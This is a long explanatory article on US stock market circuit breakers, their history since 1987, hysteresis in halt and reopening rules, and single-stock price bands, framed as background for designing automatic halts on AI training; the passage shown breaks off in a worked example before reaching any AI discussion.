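# Stock exchange circuit breakers and reopening procedures as designed hysteresis, and what they suggest for automatic AI training halts

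## Trading halts and the idea of hysteresis

A stock exchange circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading when a price or an index moves by a set amount. It is named after the electrical switch that cuts the current when a circuit overloads. The United States has two kinds. A market-wide halt stops trading in every stock when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close, starting at 7 percent. A separate system pauses trading in single stocks whose prices move too fast. Other countries have similar rules. Whoever writes such a rule must decide what triggers the halt, how long it lasts, how trading resumes and when the rule can trigger again.

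Anyone designing an automatic halt on the training of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, would have to settle the same questions. US exchanges have had market-wide halt rules since 1988 and have restarted trading after every halt. Much of what is useful in that record concerns the restart, and knowing what a halt interrupts helps explain why restarting is hard.

### The order book and how it empties

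Buyers and sellers on a modern exchange send their orders to a computer, which stores the ones it cannot yet match in a list called the order book. A limit order, such as "buy 300 shares at $10.00 or less", has a price limit and waits in the book until someone accepts that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the orders waiting on the other side, starting with the best price and, at equal prices, the oldest order.

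This kind of trading is continuous, which in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact* means that orders can arrive at any moment and the exchange handles them one at a time. Exchanges collect orders and trade them together at a single price only at particular times, such as the reopening auction that restarts trading after a halt.

Suppose the last trade in a stock took place at $10.00, and the book holds orders to buy 300 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.99, 500 at $9.90 and 500 at $9.50. Someone sends a market order to sell 600 shares. The first 300 sell for $10.00, the next 200 for $9.99 and the last 100 for $9.90, so the price drops by 1 percent. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains that the deeper an order reaches into the book, the worse the price its sender gets. Traders can also cancel their waiting orders at any time before they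 trade. If the buyers at $10.00 and $9.99 had become frightened and cancelled just before the sell order arrived, the first 500 shares would have sold for $9.90 and the last 100 for $9.50. The price would have dropped by 5 percent, with the same number of shares sold.

In the second case, liquidity disappeared. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main US financial regulators, defined liquidity as the ability to trade quickly and in large volume without moving the price much. Limit orders add to it, while market orders and cancellations reduce it, according to *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009). When prices fall fast, sellers in a hurry can use market orders while buyers cancel their recent bids to avoid overpaying. The order book can empty this way even when every computer is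 working perfectly, and the next price then depends more on whose orders are left than on what the company is worth.

### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 and 11.7 percent. President Reagan appointed a commission under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to investigate, and it delivered its findings, usually known as the Brady report, the following January (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

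*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson 2007), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes how selling led to more selling. Many large funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that relied on computer models to set how much stock to hold at each price level, with less stock at lower prices. When prices fell, these funds sold, which pushed prices down further. The S&P 500 had lost over 9 percent in the week before the crash. By Monday morning the funds had not yet made all the sales their models implied, and other traders, who could guess this, had an incentive to sell first.

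The market's trading systems then began to fail. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trade in it orderly. Sell orders so outnumbered buy orders on Monday that many specialists did not open their stocks in the first hour. At 10 o'clock, 95 stocks that made up 30 percent of the S&P 500's value were still not trading, so the published index mixed live prices with stale ones and overstated the market's level. Futures on the index had opened on time and were falling. Some traders saw the gap between the index and the futures and sent orders to sell stocks at any available price. When the stocks opened, these traders discovered that they had sold far below the prices on their screens. Later in the day, reports of completed trades ran more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their own orders had gone through. Many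 specialists had bought heavily in the morning, but they became less able to keep buying as prices fell.

Portfolio insurers had built their strategies on the assumption that the market could absorb all their selling at once, a belief that Brady's task force called the "illusion of liquidity." The market could absorb limited selling, but not that much. Only about 3 percent of publicly traded US shares changed hands during the break, the task force calculated, yet US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. The six-hundred-share order in the example above shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

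On Tuesday much of the market stopped anyway, without a plan. Carlson recounts that specialists closed about 7 percent of stocks at some point in the day. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading in many index products at 11:45, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did the same half an hour later. Stocks began to rise, then fell again when the futures markets reopened just after one o'clock. Even the prospect of a halt had reportedly led some traders to sell at once on Monday afternoon. News had spread that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, might discuss a brief closure with the NYSE, and these traders feared getting locked in.

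The task force based its case for planned halts mainly on these improvised ones. It argued that a violent enough fall will stop trading one way or another, so exchanges do better to design a halt beforehand than to wait for the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned pause would give firms time to settle their debts and confirm that everyone was solvent. It would also let the exchange publicize the imbalance between sellers and buyers, which might attract investors looking for bargains. The task force also hoped that even the possibility of a halt would make funds less likely to adopt strategies that depend on selling huge amounts in an afternoon.

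It conceded that halts interfere with hedging and can trap investors who want to get out. It answered that objection by comparing halts with disorderly closure, which is a fair comparison for 20 October 1987. The answer is much weaker for a day when prices drop sharply but the trading systems cope.

In May 1988 an interim report from the President's Working Group proposed specific thresholds for the recommended halts. All US markets for stocks, options and futures would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, which were declines of about 12 and 20 percent at the time. The Los Angeles Times, in *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, quoted Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who did not want to interfere with "an orderly market which happens to be weak and dropping sharply".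 The SEC approved the first exchange rules on 19 October 1988, exactly a year after the crash, and noted that the halts were not meant to keep markets from reaching new price levels. This explains much of how the rules handle a restart.

### Hysteresis and flapping

A switch has hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on the current reading. The standard example is a household thermostat that turns the heating on when the room drops below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. At 20°C, the heating is on if the room has been warming up from 18°C and off if it has been cooling down from 22°C.

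With a single set point of 20°C, the boiler would start at 19.9°C, stop at 20.1°C and start again minutes later. This rapid switching, called flapping, wears out equipment without making the room more comfortable. The two-degree gap prevents it. Regulators do not describe trading halts in these terms, so treating a circuit breaker as a switch with hysteresis is an interpretation of their rules. The interpretation is useful because a market that stops and restarts every few minutes may be worse than one that stays open or stays closed.

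Suppose a running machine should stop when a gauge reads above 100, and the next five readings are 101, 99, 102, 98 and 101. If the same threshold controls both stopping and restarting, the machine stops at 101, restarts at 99, stops at 102, restarts at 98 and stops again at 101. It switches five times in five readings, although the gauge has never been more than two points from the threshold.

With a separate resume level, the machine could stop above 100 but restart only below 95. It would then switch only once, stopping at the first reading and staying stopped because no later reading falls below 95. The drawback is that it would stand idle at 99 and 98, readings that would have been acceptable before the stop.

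The other common remedy is a minimum hold time, the shortest time a stop must last. With the same single threshold of 100 and a minimum hold of three readings, counting the one that caused the stop, the machine stops at 101 and stays stopped through 99 and 102. The hold has expired when 98 arrives, so the machine restarts, and the final 101 stops it again, making three switches. With a hold of four readings, the machine would have switched only once, because the hold would have expired at the final 101, which is above the threshold. A hold time on its own therefore leaves the number of switches partly to chance, since a restart depends on the reading that arrives just after the hold expires.

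The remaining flapping occurs because the trigger can fire again right after a restart. Engineers can address this by limiting re-arming (making a trigger able to fire again after it has fired) or by moving the reference, the level from which the rule measures. The table adds each of these changes to the three-reading hold.

| Rule | 101 | 99 | 102 | 98 | 101 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
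| One threshold at 100 | stop | run | stop | run | stop | 5 |
| Stop above 100, restart below 95 | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | 1 |
| One threshold, hold of three readings | stop | stop | stop | run | stop | 3 |
| The same hold, and the trigger fires only once | stop | stop | stop | run | run | 2 |
| The same hold, and the threshold moves to 105 at restart | stop | stop | stop | run | run | 2 |

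The last two rows look alike only because the readings are mild. If the fifth reading were 150, the machine with the spent trigger would keep running, while the machine with the new threshold of 105 would stop. Limiting re-arming leads to fewer halts but gives up some protection. Moving the reference gives up less, but it treats the higher readings as normal, so a series that creeps upward could raise the threshold with it.

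So a designer can choose from four devices, which real systems combine: separate conditions for stopping and restarting, a minimum hold time, limits on re-arming, and a reference that moves after a stop.

### Reopening without a recovery

US market-wide trading halts begin when prices fall to a set level, but trading can resume without any recovery in prices, unlike a thermostat, which switches on and off at different temperatures. Under the 1988 rules, a 250-point fall in the Dow closed the market for an hour, after which trading could resume with the Dow still down 250 points or more. The current rules have the same structure, with no requirement that the index rise before trading resumes. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made them permanent, explains that trading stops for 15 minutes at either of the first two trigger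 levels, after which each exchange may resume under its own reopening procedures.

A thermostat's second level is a poor fit for markets for two reasons. First, an exchange has no target for the S&P 500 comparable to a thermostat's target temperature. Keeping the market shut until prices recovered would in effect treat the lower price as wrong, and the SEC disclaimed that aim in 1988. Second, a thermometer keeps working while the heating is off, but a market-wide halt suspends the trades from which the index is calculated, so the index could not recover during the halt. The exchange could look to markets that were still open, such as those abroad, but US halts deliberately cover stocks, options and futures together, which removes the closest substitutes.

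The hysteresis in these rules therefore lies in time, procedure and re-arming. Trading first stops for a minimum period, which was an hour in 1988 and is 15 minutes now. The rules set no deadline by which a given stock must resume trading. The reopening procedure then requires buyers and sellers to agree on a current price, whether or not it is higher than before. In March 2020, when the first trigger halted the market on four days, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and every other security within 30.

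The hysteresis also depends on how the rule re-arms after a halt. If the 250-point trigger of 1988 had re-armed at reopening, any reopening price below the line would have closed the market again immediately, and the rule would have behaved like the five-switch machine in the table. Instead, the reference price, from which the rule measures falls, stayed at the previous close, and the next halt required a total fall of 400 points from it.

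Rules for single stocks use a moving reference price instead. *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, a trade-press report from WatersTechnology, described bands that confine each stock's trades to within a set percentage of its price over the previous five minutes. Once a stock has traded for a while at a new, lower price, the system measures the next fall from there, whereas the market-wide rule measures from the previous day's close until the session ends.

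The first market-wide halt showed one drawback of reopening without a recovery. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, by then the first trigger, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. It resumed at 3:06 because thirty minutes had passed. Prices kept falling, and 24 minutes later the index hit the second trigger, at 550 points, which closed the market for the rest of the day. The minimum hold and the deeper second trigger had prevented flapping in the strict sense, but trading still stopped twice within an hour.

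The four halts of March 2020 showed the other drawback, the gap between one trigger and the next. On each of those days the S&P 500 fell further after trading resumed, to lows of 8.01, 9.58, 12.18 and 9.83 percent below the previous close. The next trigger was at 13 percent, so on 16 March, the worst of the four days, the index went from 7 percent to more than 12 percent below the previous close without a second market-wide halt.

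## Market-wide halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

The current US rule has three triggers, and the S&P 500 narrowly missed the second, at 13 percent, on 16 March 2020. All US stock exchanges have the same rule, which responds only to falls. On 13 March, between the second and third halts of that month, the index rose 9.3 percent without a halt, according to the NYSE's account in an SEC notice (2021).

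### The three levels

Each day's reference price is the S&P 500's close on the previous trading day. Level 1 is a fall of 7 percent from that price, Level 2 a fall of 13 percent and Level 3 a fall of 20 percent. If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A fall to 5,580 or 5,220 stops trading in all US stocks for at least 15 minutes, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall to 4,800 closes the market for the rest of the day.

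Levels 1 and 2 can halt trading only between 9:30 a.m., when the regular session opens, and 3:25 p.m. The session ends at 4:00 with a closing auction in each stock, for which traders submit orders in advance. At the time the NYSE proposed the present rule, it restricted the entry and cancellation of those orders after 3:45. The exchange argued in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2011) that a halt beginning at 3:25 would end at 3:40, leaving five minutes for stocks to reopen before the restrictions began.

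From 3:25 onward, only Level 3 can stop trading. On the Tuesday in the example, the index could drop from 5,700 to 4,900 at 3:30, a loss of more than 18 percent on the day, and trading would continue. In the 2011 notice, the SEC asked whether exchanges should end the session early after a sudden late fall of less than 20 percent. The rule it later approved has no such provision, so the last 35 minutes have much weaker protection than the rest of the day.

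A single index reading at the threshold is enough to trigger a US halt. South Korea's exchange uses similar thresholds of 8, 15 and 20 percent, with 20-minute halts at the first two levels. When it stopped trading on 7 July 2026, the index had been down more than 8 percent for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit braker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The one-minute delay filters out momentary dips, but it has not made halts rare. The halt on 29 July, covered in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), was the eighth of the year.

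### How the halt reaches every exchange

Many exchanges trade the same US stocks, so a halt works only if all of them stop together. The exchanges rely on two central data services, called securities information processors, which collect prices from every exchange and send them to subscribers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and several large trading firms after the March 2020 halts, describes the halt sequence.

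At 7:00 and 8:00 a.m., one of the two services calculates the day's three trigger values from the S&P 500's previous close. From 9:30 it receives a new value of the index every second. When a value reaches a trigger, the service sends a breach message to the subscribers of both services. Each stock's listing exchange, the one where the company chose to list its shares, then sends a halt message for the stock. Fifteen minutes later it sends a resume message. Other exchanges generally wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock before trading it again.

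Some exchanges also time the halt themselves. Cboe, which runs four US stock exchanges, holds any early resume message from a listing exchange until its own 15-minute timer runs out, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, stops off-exchange trading, and options exchanges must stop as well.

In March 2020 the chain worked almost completely. More than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading promptly on each of the four days, as did about 900,000 options series. But the options exchanges were slightly slow and had to cancel about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts began. Nasdaq's options exchanges accounted for about 4,800 of the canceled trades and have since changed their systems to respond faster.

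All three halts depend on the value of the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, calculates it separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks that the three results agree. But the same company runs all three centers, and the NYSE acknowledged in its 2021 filing with the SEC that the index "remains a single point of failure". S&P Dow Jones Indices has said it intends to have an outside organization calculate the index independently.

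The exchanges also considered triggering halts from the price of a traded product, such as SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. They decided against it because a burst of orders can distort the price of a single product much more easily than an index of 500 stocks. On 21 December 2020, a sudden rush of buying pushed SPY from around $365 to $378.46, and it fell back to $367.50, all in less than a second. A similar drop, if large enough, could halt the entire market because of a problem in one order book.

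An index can still go stale, as it did on the morning of 19 October 1987. The SEC raised a modern version of this problem in 2011. If a crash triggered pauses in many single stocks at once, the index would keep using their last prices and might show a 7 percent fall too late. That did not happen in March 2020. On the 9th and 12th, exchanges paused single stocks and funds 101 times, but only three of the paused securities belonged to the S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the episode did not show whether such pauses would delay a market-wide halt, because so few of them came before the halts.

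### Once a day at each level

Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger a halt only once in a trading day. Suppose on the Tuesday in the example the index drops to 5,580 at 10:40 a.m. Trading stops, and when it resumes at 10:55 the index stands at 5,550. By noon it has recovered to 5,650. At 1:15 p.m. it falls through 5,580 again, but trading continues because Level 1 will not re-arm until Wednesday. The next halt would come at 5,220.

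Re-arming Level 1 at 10:55 would have closed the market again at once, as with the 1988 triggers. A gentler rule might re-arm it only after the index had climbed back above 5,580. This would have allowed trading at noon but halted it again at 1:15, and could have kept halting it each time the index fell back to 5,580 until 3:25.

Under the actual rule, a day can contain at most two temporary halts and one closure. That makes at most five switches (stop, restart, stop, restart, stop), counted the same way as the earlier machine readings, however often the index crosses a threshold. But the cap does not guarantee any minimum time between halts. If sell orders so outweighed buy orders during the first halt that stocks reopened with the index at 5,200, Level 2 would trigger immediately.

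The NYSE illustrates the limit in its FAQ with an index that falls another 7 percent after a Level 1 halt without triggering a second one. But a further 7 percent fall from 5,580 would take the index to about 5,189, which is below the Level 2 threshold. The example works only if the index first rises above roughly 5,613.

The NYSE's 2011 proposal stated the limit without defending it separately. The exchange wanted to minimize disruption by letting trading continue after a short halt, and a trigger that could fire repeatedly would have defeated that purpose. The drawback is that once trading resumes after the first halt, no market-wide halt can trigger between 5,580 and 5,220. The index fell through the corresponding range on 16 March 2020.

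### From Dow points to percentages

The 7, 13 and 20 percent levels result from four redesigns since 1988. Most corrected a fault that had appeared while the previous version was in use.

| Approved | Triggers | Size of fall when approved | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 12 and 19 percent | 1 hour and 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 4.5 and 7 percent | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
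| January 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points | 5.4 and 8.5 percent | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow | the same | 30 minutes to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| May 2012 | 7, 13 and 20 percent of the S&P 500 | the same | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at Level 3 |

The official aim of the halts in 1988 was an "enhanced opportunity to assess information during times of extreme market movements" (quoted in Connault, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*). An hour seemed reasonable for that. By 1996 exchanges and brokers had better technology for handling large numbers of one-sided orders, and the SEC approved halving the length of the halts for that reason.

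A more serious problem was that rising stock prices had reduced the 250-point trigger from a 12 percent fall to a 4.5 percent fall. In January 1997 the SEC let the exchanges raise the triggers to 350 and 550 points, and said it would work with the markets to review them at least once a year. Prices kept rising, and by 27 October of that year a 350-point fall was only 4.54 percent.

The first market-wide halt came on October 27, 1997. The Dow reached the second trigger at 3:30 p.m., and because less than an hour of the session was left, the market closed early, with the Dow down 554 points, or 7.2 percent. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little evidence of the kind of liquidity shortage that would justify a halt. They wanted halts only for falls abrupt enough to threaten improvised closures like those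 of 1987. Many in the industry also thought the two triggers were too close together, and that the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling after the first halt.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow. At the start of each quarter they converted these into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month and rounding to the nearest 50. This slowed the drift but did not end it, because the point values stayed fixed for three months. The length of a halt depended on the time of day. A 10 percent fall stopped trading for an hour before 2:00 p.m. and for half an hour between 2:00 and 2:30, but had no effect later in the day.

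These triggers were too high to halt trading during the next emergency, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 percent by 2:45 p.m., most of it within minutes, and then rebounded almost as fast. Some stocks briefly traded at one cent. The fall never reached the 10 percent required for a Level 1 halt, and even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered one after 2:30 p.m. A joint advisory committee of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, recommended an overhaul, and the exchanges proposed one in 2011.

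The exchanges gave a reason for each change. They replaced the Dow's 30 stocks with the S&P 500 because it covers more of the market, and because the most heavily traded index futures and funds follow it, which makes halts easier to coordinate. They recalculated the triggers daily instead of quarterly so that the 7 percent trigger would always correspond to a 7 percent fall. They lowered Level 1 from 10 percent because the Flash Crash suggested that 10 was too high. They shortened the halts to 15 minutes partly because lower triggers would presumably fire more often, and partly because information now travels much faster. Shorter halts let them move the cut-off from 2:30 to 3:25. The SEC (2012) approved the changes as a pilot with an expiry date.

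Two days, 27 October 1997 and the Flash Crash, largely explain the choice of 7 percent. The MWCB Working Group wrote that the industry had decided "in effect, to split the difference" between triggers that had proved too low and too high, and it conceded that nobody could set the levels precisely. If the S&P 500 had fallen as far as the Dow on both days, the 2012 rule would have stopped trading in the Flash Crash but probably not in 1997, when the fall reached 7 percent only in the last few minutes before 3:30. The 7 percent trigger was not tested until 2020.

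### The four halts of March 2020

All four were Level 1 halts, and they came within eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The percentages in the table are falls from the previous day's close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | After reopening | Low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | recovered to 5.5%, then fell | 8.01% | 7.6% |
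| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | recovered somewhat, then fell | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | resumed lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | fell further, then rallied | 9.83% | 5.2% |

On 9 March, after a weekend of bad news about the virus and a collapse in oil prices, the market fell 7 percent in just over four minutes from the open. The second halt came after global health authorities declared a pandemic. People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed that day's triggers as 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, so the S&P 500 had closed at about 2,741 the day before. It ended the day 9.5 percent lower, at about 2,481, which lowered the next day's triggers.

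The third halt, on 16 March, began one second after the opening bell. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero the day before, but sellers overwhelmed buyers. Most S&P 500 stocks had not yet completed the auction that opens trading on their listing exchange. In the 1987 crash, unopened stocks had kept the published index too high. After a turbulent day in August 2015, S&P began calculating the index from consolidated prices, which include trades on other exchanges. The NYSE thought this change had probably helped the index reflect real conditions before the halts.

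Unlike the other three halts, the one on 18 March came after all the stocks had been trading for hours. The index had been sliding since about 10:45 a.m. Stocks reopened faster than on the other three days, and the MWCB Working Group suggested several reasons: traders had a clearer idea of prices, the decline had been gradual, and everyone had already been through three halts in just over a week.

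Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of trading, and some people wondered whether halting so early made sense. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms, which the SEC had asked for in late 2019, considered three alternatives: starting the rule at 9:45, setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, and skipping Level 1 when overnight futures had already fallen by 7 percent. It rejected all three because the first minutes are often the most volatile, and important news could break at 9:29 with no warning overnight. Several members who had doubted the early halt on 9 March changed their minds after the later halts.

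The task force argued this partly because it did not want to replace a rule that traders now understood with a more complicated one that nobody had tried. That is a reasonable preference for a mechanism that people use only in emergencies, but it meant the task force judged the alternatives without any experience of them.

### Keeping futures in step

Futures on the S&P 500 are contracts whose value follows the index. They trade nearly around the clock on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), so they often react to news before the stock market opens. Their overnight safeguard is a price limit rather than a halt. Traders can keep buying and selling at or above the limit, but not below it.

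Before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, the main S&P 500 futures contract fell to its overnight limit, then 5 percent, and could go no lower. Its price before the opening therefore showed that traders expected a fall of at least 5 percent, but not whether they expected the 7 percent fall that would trigger a halt. At the task force's request, CME widened the limit to 7 percent from 12 October 2020. Lowering Level 1 to 5 percent would also have made the two thresholds match, but the MWCB Working Group opposed this because of the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

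During the day, CME stops trading its index futures when the stock market halts. It does not subscribe to the data feeds that carry the halt messages, so in March 2020 its staff relied on a conference call among the exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. On each of the four days, the NYSE opened this call before the index had fallen 7 percent. When NYSE staff announced the halt, CME staff stopped the futures by hand, about a minute after the trigger. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. CME let the trades stand, whereas the options exchanges had cancelled theirs.

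Another change, in effect since October 2020, lets index futures resume trading 10 minutes into a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before stocks can. This is meant to give traders a current price for the whole market before they settle on prices for individual stocks. The rule doesn't make reopening depend on that price, so stocks may reopen even if futures are still falling.

*Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper from the trading firm Optiver, supports going further. Optiver thinks the March 2020 halts worked well but wants coordinated rules for the hours before the opening, when futures and stock funds trade under separate rules. It would replace the overnight price limit with a halt that allows futures to reopen afterward. This would address the early March problem more directly than a wider limit, because futures stuck at 7 percent can't show a 10 percent fall, just as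 futures stuck at 5 percent couldn't show a 7 percent fall.

### A permanent rule with tests and reviews

The 2012 rule remained a pilot for nearly a decade. In July 2021 the NYSE asked to make it permanent without changing the levels or the length of the halts. The SEC did not accept the first version, objecting that it included no continuing assessment of whether the design remained suitable and no commitment by the exchange to take part in tests. The NYSE added both, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot would have expired.

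The approval was based on how the mechanism had performed. The market had stopped at the right level on all four days and reopened without apparent harm. The SEC considered the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts had calmed prices.

The new duties are to test the halt system and to review the rule itself. Each year, certain brokerage firms must take part in at least one test and attest that they can receive the halt and resume messages, process the related market data and send orders after a halt, or that they have tried to. A firm that fails to process a message must tell the exchange which one. After any real halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5 percent or an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt, but they only have to report on that review if they recommend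 a change.

These reviews address the weakness of the 1990s, when the SEC planned to revisit the triggers every year but a rising market made them outdated within nine months. A review that starts automatically after a 5 percent fall is harder to put off, and it also covers near misses like the Flash Crash, when the failure was the lack of a halt. The March 2020 halts were still the most recent in April 2025, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* (2025).

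No Level 3 halt has ever occurred, so the exchanges have only tested the procedure. In June 2019 they first tested how they would reopen the morning after one. While preparing, they found that the listing exchanges planned to open in several different ways, and that one of the central data services would have rejected the listing exchanges' official closing prices because it processed them as trades, which it did not accept during a halt. The exchanges agreed to use their ordinary opening procedures the day after a Level 3 halt, corrected the handling of closing prices in March 2020, and tested the new opening successfully that September.

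## Price bands and five-minute pauses for single stocks

A single stock can collapse without triggering a market-wide halt, as some did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when they briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges responded with single-stock circuit breakers, which paused trading in a stock after its price moved too far within a few minutes.

Whatever their threshold, those breakers could pause a stock only after a trade had triggered them, so they could not prevent that trade, even if it was at one cent. One mistyped order in a nearly empty order book could also move the price far enough to pause a stock that was otherwise trading normally.

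Limit up-limit down (LULD), the system that replaced them, sets a lower and an upper price band around each stock's recent price and requires exchanges to prevent trades outside the bands. Trading pauses only if the stock stays at a band.

Suppose a stock last traded at $10.00, and the only bids left are for 500 shares at $9.90 and 500 at $4.00. Someone sends a market order to sell 600 shares. Under the older breakers, the last 100 shares would sell for $4.00 before trading paused. With a lower band at $9.50, the first 500 shares still sell for $9.90, but the other 100 can't sell for less than $9.50.

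The exchanges filed the LULD plan in April 2011, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reprints its current text. According to the plan, the bands prevent trades at outlying prices, while the pauses "accommodate more fundamental price moves". Traders should correct a mistakenly low price within seconds by buying the stock. They won't do that if the price fell because of terrible news about the company, so the stock needs some way to reach a new price outside the bands.

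LULD started as a trial on 8 April 2013. The SEC made it permanent in April 2019 (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). The committee is made up of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, which run the plan jointly.

### How the bands move

The two securities information processors, which also relay market-wide halt messages, calculate every stock's bands between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. They start from a reference price, which is the arithmetic mean of the prices of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. If there were no such trades, the old reference price stays in force. The bands lie a set percentage, p, below and above it:

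lower band = reference price × (1 − p)

upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

The processors round the results to the nearest cent. The percentage depends on the stock's tier and on its closing price the day before.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Less than $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

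Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, along with heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like stocks. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily movement, are always in Tier 2, and their bands widen with the multiple. For example, a fund that aims for three times the index's daily movement and closed above $3.00 has bands of 30 percent.

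In the last 25 minutes of the session, the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or less. Large stocks then have 10 percent bands, the same as most small ones.

The processors recalculate the five-minute average continuously, but a new average becomes the reference price only when it differs from the current reference price by at least 1 percent. Each new reference price must then last at least 30 seconds. A gap and a minimum hold time can keep a switch from flapping, and here they steady the thresholds themselves. Without them, the bands for a busy stock could shift many times a second, and traders would have trouble knowing which prices were allowed.

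Because the reference price follows the stock, the bands limit how fast the price moves but not how far. A Tier 1 stock that falls by 1 percent a minute and trades at an even pace stays about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average. The delay in updating the reference price can widen that gap by about another percentage point, which still doesn't reach a 5 percent band. The stock could lose 45 percent of its value in an hour without touching the band. LULD protects against sudden gaps in the order book but does little for investors in a steadily collapsing company.

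### Limit states and trading pauses

The national best bid is the highest price a buyer is displaying on any exchange, and the national best offer is the lowest price a seller is displaying. A stock enters a limit state when the best offer equals the lower band or the best bid equals the upper band. In a falling market, this means sellers have cut their prices as far as the rule allows and still have shares to sell.

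During a limit state, the processor stops updating the bands, and trading can continue but only at prices within them. If the lower band is $47.50, a buyer can still display a bid of $47.40, but the processor marks it as non-executable, so a seller willing to accept that price has to wait.

The limit state lasts up to 15 seconds. It ends early if traders fill or cancel every offer at the band, and the processor then immediately calculates new bands from the last five minutes of trades. As with a thermostat, the conditions for entering and leaving differ. A single offer at the band is enough to start a limit state, but every offer there must be gone for it to end early.

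If shares remain on offer after 15 seconds, the stock's listing exchange declares a trading pause, and the stock stops trading everywhere. Traders can still display bids and offers. Five minutes later, the listing exchange tries to restart trading with a reopening auction, and the pause ends only when the exchange reports a reopening price. The pause therefore lasts at least five minutes and has no maximum length. If it is still in effect in the last ten minutes of the session, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

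The 15-second wait is the main difference from the US market-wide rule, under which one index reading can stop all trading. A wait makes more sense for a single stock because one order can distort its price, and a few seconds give other traders time to respond. The bands also make waiting safer by preventing trades outside them in the meantime.

Sometimes the market for a stock breaks down without entering a limit state. The best bid may drop below the lower band while the best offer stays inside the bands, which the plan calls a straddle state. Buyers and sellers are then too far apart to trade, but the 15-second countdown doesn't start because no one is offering shares at the lower band. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading has become abnormal, but doesn't have to.

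After a pause, exchanges may not resume trading in a stock until it has price bands again, and the new bands normally start from the auction price. If a systems problem prevents the listing exchange from reopening the stock, the plan lets the processor use the band at which the stock got stuck as the new reference price. The processor must wait until at least ten minutes after the pause began. For the first 30 seconds, it triples the usual percentages because, without an auction, nobody yet knows where the stock should trade.

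### A $50 stock in a sudden fall

Suppose a new reference price of $50.00 takes effect for a Tier 1 stock at 10:00:00. With 5 percent bands, the stock can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. A rush of sell orders then uses up the nearby bids.

| Time | What happens | Reference price | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Normal trading | $50.00 | $47.50 | $52.50 |
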